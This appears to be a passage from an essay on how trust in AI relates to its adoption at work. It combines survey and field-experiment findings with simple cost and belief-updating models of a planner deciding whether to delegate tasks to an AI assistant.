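The abstract describes the decline as "a calibration process rather than simple habituation", in which experience corrects people's expectations. The decline in willingness fits this, but doesn't establish it. To show that trust became better calibrated, a study would have to measure how often the AI was right. AI systems also improved during those ten months, so trust should have fallen only if people had started out expecting too much.

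The panel data could provide a better test. If experience is the cause, willingness should have fallen more among people who used AI often than among those who rarely used it. It should also have fallen most among those with the highest expectations, though people who give unusually high answers the first time tend to give lower ones the next time anyway. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by using the first wave to sort people by their expectations and measuring change only from the second wave on.

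### More failures from a better system

An AI can improve and still seem worse if people give it harder tasks. Suppose that last year the planner's assistant got 95% of routine letters and 60% of contracts right. One job in ten was a contract, so it got 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% of all jobs right. This year, it gets 97% of letters and 70% of contracts right, but three jobs in ten are contracts, so its overall rate is 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 70 = 88.9%. If the planner judges it by how often she has to correct it, her trust will fall even though it has improved at both tasks.

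People seem to be giving AI longer jobs. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites data in which the average request grew from about 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), mainly because of programming. Longer requests are not always harder, since pasting in all the relevant documents may make the job easier. The same paper describes people asking AI to write two-sentence emails, so they are handing over more easy tasks as well.

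This explanation fits the panel data poorly. Participants became less willing to delegate personal tasks in particular, and there is no obvious reason those tasks would have become harder within ten months. A survey could test the explanation by asking every year, in the same words, how much people trust AI with one specific job, such as drafting a one-page letter.

### Required use and private information

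Willingness to delegate held up better for professional writing than for personal tasks, perhaps because professional writing is less private or easier to check. Employers' demands might also explain the difference, but the panel measured willingness, and an employer can require people to use AI without making them more willing to use it. Many workers can also choose whether to use AI. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, distinguishes AI use that employers introduce from use that employees start themselves. It found that 64% of employees used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. The 64% can include people who try a chatbot twice a year and don't trust it much.

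A more informative analysis would compare employees who must use AI with those who chose to. If pressure from employers explains why use is rising while confidence falls, the employees who use AI often but trust it little should mainly be those who must use it.

Concern about data fits the panel results better, because participants became less willing both to disclose information and to delegate tasks. Disclosing and delegating are hard to separate when the task is personal. To get help with a letter to her sister about their mother's illness, the planner would have to tell the AI about the illness, and she might refuse even if she were certain the letter would be good. An order to a yoghurt supplier reveals much less about her.

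Researchers could separate doubts about privacy from doubts about quality by asking people to delegate a letter to either of two versions of the same AI, one that runs entirely on their own computer and one that sends their text to a company. If people were willing to use only the first, making the AI more accurate would not persuade them to use the second.

### Why use can grow even if trust falls

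Falling trust need not reduce use, because people compare AI with the alternative. Suppose three planners each think their own forecasts are right in 70% of weeks, and each uses the software only if she thinks it does better:

| | Trust last year | Trust this year |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 95% | 80% |
| Planner B | 90% | 75% |
| Planner C | 60% | 75% |
| Average | 82% | 77% |
| Number who use the software | 2 | 3 |

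Average trust has fallen, yet one more planner uses the software. The two enthusiasts have more realistic expectations of it but still prefer it to their own forecasts, and the sceptic now trusts it enough to use it. If the software is right in about 77% of weeks, all three also judge its accuracy better than before. An employer who saw only the averages might start an unnecessary campaign to restore trust.

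Lawyers are an example of people who benefit from a tool they know to be unreliable. In Anthropic's analysis of more than 80,000 responses about how people use AI, nearly half of the lawyers mentioned running into its unreliability (TIME, 2026). Lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits for decision-making. They may meet more errors because they use AI for difficult questions, or notice more because their work trains them to check.

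What people say about delegation can also differ from what they do, so *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, treats trust and trusting behaviour separately. While the IWM panel was becoming less willing to delegate, *The Cognitive Divergence* reports that automation's share of AI conversations elsewhere rose from 41% in January 2025 to 45% in November. However, a count of conversations gives most weight to the heaviest users, while a survey counts everyone once. If one planner starts having ten automated conversations a day and nine colleagues each give up their one daily conversation, the total rises even though most of the team has become more cautious.

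## How well can trust predict the adoption of AI at work?

Trust can predict whether a worker adopts an AI tool only if she is free to choose and her trust is close to the level at which her decision would change. A simple model shows where that level lies.

The planner can write a letter to a supplier herself or have an AI assistant draft it. She uses the assistant if she expects that to cost less, counting both her time and the risk of a mistake:

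k + L / n + (1 − t) × M < w + (1 − s) × M

- w is the cost of her time if she writes the letter herself, and k is the cost of instructing the assistant and checking its draft.
- L is the one-off cost of learning the tool, which she spreads over the n letters she expects to write with it.
- t is her trust, meaning how likely she thinks it is that the assistant's letter will be right after her usual check. s is her self-confidence, the same belief about her own letter.
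- M is the cost of a mistake.

Rearranged, the rule gives the least trust she needs:

t > s − (w − k − L / n) / M

Suppose a letter takes €10 worth of her time to write herself and €6 with the assistant, and learning the tool costs €20, spread over 50 letters. She then saves €3.60 a letter. If her self-confidence is 0.95 and a mistake costs €20, she needs trust above 0.77 to start using the assistant. Once she has learned the tool, the learning cost no longer counts, and she needs trust above only 0.75 to continue. If a mistake costs €200, she needs trust above 0.93 to start. She may therefore use an assistant she considers clearly worse than herself when mistakes cost little, but not when they are expensive.

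Several influences on whether she uses the tool don't depend on t. Her employer can block the tool or require it. Habit can keep her working as before unless the other option is much better, as in Gao and Lee's rule for plant operators. Learning from a colleague how to write instructions lowers L, though hearing a colleague complain that the tool made up a price lowers t.

In the cheap-letter example, the worker starts using AI when her trust rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so a further rise to 0.90 doesn't change her decision. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many workers are near their threshold for using AI, as well as their average trust.

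### Two equally good tools with different first weeks

Two wholesalers each give 100 planners an assistant that normally gets 90% of letters right. At the second wholesaler, the assistant gets only 70% right in the first week because someone loaded an old price list. The IT department then corrects the list, and from the second week the two assistants are equally good.

Each planner starts with a belief of 0.8 and a strength of 10. She writes five letters a week with the assistant, updates her belief by the Beta-Bernoulli model, and stops using the assistant if her belief is below 0.75 at the end of a week. If four of the first five letters are right, her belief is 12 / 15 = 0.80 and she continues. If three are right, it is 11 / 15 = 0.73 and she stops.

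The chance of three or fewer correct letters in the first week is 8% at the first wholesaler and 47% at the second. After four weeks, about 91 planners still use the assistant at the first wholesaler and about 52 at the second. Those who stopped no longer see its letters, so they don't return when the price list is corrected.

The result depends on how much the assistant saves. If it saved €7 a letter instead of €4, planners would keep using it as long as their belief was at least 0.60, and fewer than one in 100 would give up at either wholesaler.

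### What workers believe and what they do

Workers' beliefs about a tool's value only weakly predict whether they use it. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024). Among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it within two weeks.

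Humlum and Vestergaard also told some workers, chosen at random, how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. Chicago Booth reports that these workers raised their estimates, but a follow-up survey found no increase in use. The random selection makes this better evidence about cause than most surveys offer. Workers said the main barriers were employers' restrictions and a need for training, and learning about time savings doesn't remove either one. But the information was about speed rather than accuracy, so a change in trust might have had more effect.

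Workers can also underestimate how much they will use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how people said they would like to do a task with how they did it. The two differed clearly for 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. A forecast based on stated plans could miss much of this casual use, which takes little effort or trust.

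### What predicts uptake in workplaces

In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 27.4% in early 2026. The best predictor of frequent use was whether employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Employees who said it had were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than demographically similar employees who did not.

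Trust in the organisation's leaders mattered much less, with each extra standard deviation adding 1.6 points. The analysis did not measure trust in AI itself. Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to report a clear plan. Makridis suggests that people infer the plan from how their managers talk to them rather than from formal announcements.

A clear plan may cause much less than the full 27-point gap in frequent use. People who use AI every day are more likely to have noticed their employer's plan, and a software company is more likely than a restaurant to have both a plan and frequent users. Makridis does not claim to have identified a cause. If a plan did cause the whole gap, giving a clear one to the 74% of employees who don't report having one would raise frequent use by about 20 points (0.74 × 27), to 47%, which is better read as an upper limit than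 as a forecast.

The Gallup data also show how individuals moved between levels of use from one survey to their next:

| Use in one survey | Never in the next | Occasional in the next | Frequent in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or once a year at most | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

A forecaster could use this table without knowing anything about trust. If the rates stayed the same, frequent users would level off at about 43% of employees. But the rates have changed. About one in five occasional users became frequent users by 2024, one in three by the second quarter of 2025, and one in four by early 2026, though the time between surveys also changed. To predict the next change, a forecaster would need to know why people move up or drop out, and trust could help explain that.

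### Who used Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Word. They could use it as much or as little as they liked. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft at the time.

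More than 90% of workers given Copilot tried it within six months, so access was enough for almost everyone to try it. Weekly use peaked at 55% when they first received it and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Some of the decline may reflect disappointment, but curiosity and introductory training had probably raised use at the start.

Workers who used Copilot in at least half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email as a result. Most of the others could have used it in the same programs without paying for it, though they may have had less to gain.

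A worker's firm was the best available predictor of how much they used Copilot. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the lowest-use firm to 75% at the highest. Firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for workers' earlier habits in email, meetings and documents. Although the experiment randomized access to Copilot, it did not randomize where people worked, so it can't show which features of a firm raised use. Dillon and colleagues suggest training or managers' practices as possible reasons, but they could not measure these and did not measure trust.

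Having more coworkers with Copilot made little difference to how often workers used it. Going from none to the median share of 11.9% was associated with an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks a worker used it. PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more* describes other research from Microsoft in which people who saw colleagues use AI were substantially more likely to become active users. Both results may be right, because a colleague can have a licence without anyone seeing her use it. But people who see each other use AI also tend to share a manager and a kind of work, which could explain the second result even if colleagues don't influence each other.

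### People who use AI more fear it more

Fear of losing a job to AI does not seem to keep workers from using it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). Workers who used generative AI on the job estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing their job to it within two years, compared with 18% among those who didn't use it. Among users in similar occupations, those who used it ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average.

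Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, found the same pattern in the Gallup data. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among employees who felt most respected at work.

Neither survey shows whether use causes fear. Hartley and colleagues think that using AI teaches workers how much of their job it can do. It is also possible that people whose work AI does well have reason both to use it and to worry. In either case, fear may reflect high trust, since a planner who worries that the assistant will replace her must believe that it writes good letters. A survey that combines fear and distrust into one "negative attitude to AI" score would therefore predict use poorly.

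### From one worker to a whole workplace

Colleagues also learn from one another, which can change how many people use a tool even if average trust stays the same. If three planners have trust levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and share a threshold of 0.75, one of them uses the assistant. If they talk until they all reach the average, 0.7, nobody does. With a threshold of 0.65, the same conversation would raise the number of users from two to three.

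Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated this kind of learning. (Ahana Biswas is not the Biswas of the belief-updating experiments.) In the simulation, 400 artificial workers face 100 tasks each. For every task, they work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The value of accepting an answer unchecked is

trust − cost + b × (share of neighbours who did so last time)

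where b is how strongly people copy what they see.

When workers only shared their experiences of the AI, their trust converged, but they accepted wrong answers about as often as before. Copying had a much larger effect. As the strength of copying (b) rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which workers checked the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%. Making checks visible to others raised this share to nearly 100% if people copied checks strongly enough. Making checks easier raised it only from 4% to 12%.

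These figures describe what could happen under the simulation's rules, and Biswas does not offer them as a forecast. The AI's quality and the network of colleagues never change, and b is assumed rather than measured. The simulation still gives a reason not to treat a rise in use as proof of a rise in trust, because visible use can spread by imitation.

### Choosing among systems of unknown quality

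Workers and employers often have to choose a system before they can tell whether it is good. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices with 330 people. Each person made 30 decisions about skin images, loans and hotel reviews that might be fake, alone or by handing the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

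Some people saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones. With or without the label, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Delegation fell, as it should have, but not by enough. With nine bad systems, even one with a high label had only a one in four chance of being good, so its expected accuracy was 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 15 = 34%, while the researchers expected people to get about 55% right by themselves.

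The label did not clearly change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. Over ten decisions, it led to about 1.2 more correct answers when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. An employer who counted only how often people used AI would have missed this benefit.

Another group learned exactly which system was good, but still delegated only 57.7% of decisions to it. They may have made the rest themselves because they were overconfident or wanted to stay in control, since lack of information can't explain it.

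Erlei and colleagues replaced all ten systems after every decision, so participants couldn't learn over time how well any one system performed. They also kept prices fixed and gave immediate feedback. At work, people usually spend months using a system their employer chose, so they have more chance to learn how well it performs, though it's harder to avoid if it's bad.

### Experience with a model that no longer exists

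AI companies replace their models every few months, so workers may base their trust on a version they no longer use. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a user's idea of a system can stay tied to an earlier version after a change such as retraining or a new interface. Trust that was well calibrated can then become too high or too low, even if the user does nothing differently.

The planner has seen 100 letters from the old version, of which 80 were right. If the new version gets 95% right and she counts every letter equally, her belief after 20 new letters is (80 + 19) / 120 = 0.83, well below 0.95. If the new version gets only 60% right, her belief is (80 + 12) / 120 = 0.77, so with a threshold of 0.75 she keeps using an assistant that she should drop. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after an update lowered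 performance.

Forecasters, like the planner, are relying on evidence about older tools. The Copilot experiment ended in October 2024, so its 37% figure reflects reactions to a much weaker assistant than workers have now. Workers who gave up on that assistant may not know how much AI assistants have improved.

Workers' experience with other tasks and tools makes adoption even harder to predict. People carry part of their trust from one task to the next, so their use of an assistant for sales forecasts may depend on whether the company first introduced it for letters or for legal questions. Trust can also carry over between products. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Predicting whether workers will adopt a new tool therefore requires information about what they tried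 before.

### Short trials measure first reactions

A trial that lasts a few weeks can't show how people will use a tool once they are used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that behaviour changes with repeated use.

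They separate effects that most trials combine. An invented example for week 20 shows how:

| Planners' access to the software | Good orders in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 74% |
| Got it for the first time in week 20 | 80% |
| Had it since week 1 | 77% |
| Had it from week 1 but lost it in week 20 | 71% |

The immediate effect is 80 − 74 = +6 points. The habituation effect, which comes from having used the software before, is 77 − 80 = −3. The overall effect is the sum of the two, +3. The planners who lost the software do 3 points worse than those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi call a negative skilling effect.

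To measure all of these, they propose giving some people the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. Many trials instead decide at random for each case whether to show the algorithm's advice. This can bias the result, because a worker who sees advice on half of her cases gets used to it differently from one who always sees it.

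The same design could measure adoption if researchers recorded both whether people used the tool and how good their decisions were. They could then estimate, for example, how much of the fall in Copilot use came from experience with the tool and how much from the time of year. A forecast based only on the first week would have put use at 55% of workers, about one and a half times the later figure.

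But the design assumes that the algorithm stays the same and that workers don't influence one another. These assumptions fail if the AI company updates its model in week 10 or if colleagues share tips.

### Does use follow capability?

Forecasting use from capability alone leaves out most of the steps between a better model and a worker's decision to use it. A better model lowers k if its drafts need less checking, but it raises t only after workers notice the improvement, and it doesn't lift an employer's ban. In a hypothetical company of 100 workers, a tool would benefit 80, of whom 60% have access. If 90% of the workers with access try it and 70% of those who try it continue, the company has 30 users. A better model that would benefit 90 workers raises the number of users to 34 if nothing else changes. Giving everyone access to the old model raises it to 50.

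Better models can change the other shares too, and there is a good case that large gains in capability will outweigh distrust. In the example of the two wholesalers, a bad first week stopped mattering once the tool saved enough time. In the Gallup data, frequent use almost tripled in about three years, even though many workers feared for their jobs. Hartley and colleagues also found higher adoption in occupations whose tasks suit language models. Adoption was about 11 percentage points higher for each 0.2 increase on a measure of this exposure that runs from 0 to 1. If a tool is good enough, employers may require it or let it do the whole job, and then the worker's trust hardly matters.

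That case is strongest for frequent tasks with cheap mistakes. Where a mistake costs €2,000, even saving the planner €9 of time lowers the trust she needs by less than half a percentage point. She still has to believe the assistant is about as accurate as she is, and she can't easily learn that from a handful of contracts. Hartley and colleagues also note that use didn't always follow exposure. Managers used AI more than their tasks would suggest, and office and administrative workers used it less.

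Recent trends don't settle the question. Hartley and colleagues found that the share of workers who used generative AI, however often, levelled off in the second half of 2025, although models kept improving. But in the Gallup data, frequent use rose from 19.0% in the second quarter to 25.0% in the fourth. Better models may have done more to increase use among existing users than to attract new ones.

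The next major model release offers a better test. If people who gave up on an earlier version return within weeks, without new training or pressure from their employers, improved capability is probably enough to overcome their distrust. If they return only after someone shows them what the new version can do, forecasts based on capability alone will predict adoption too early.
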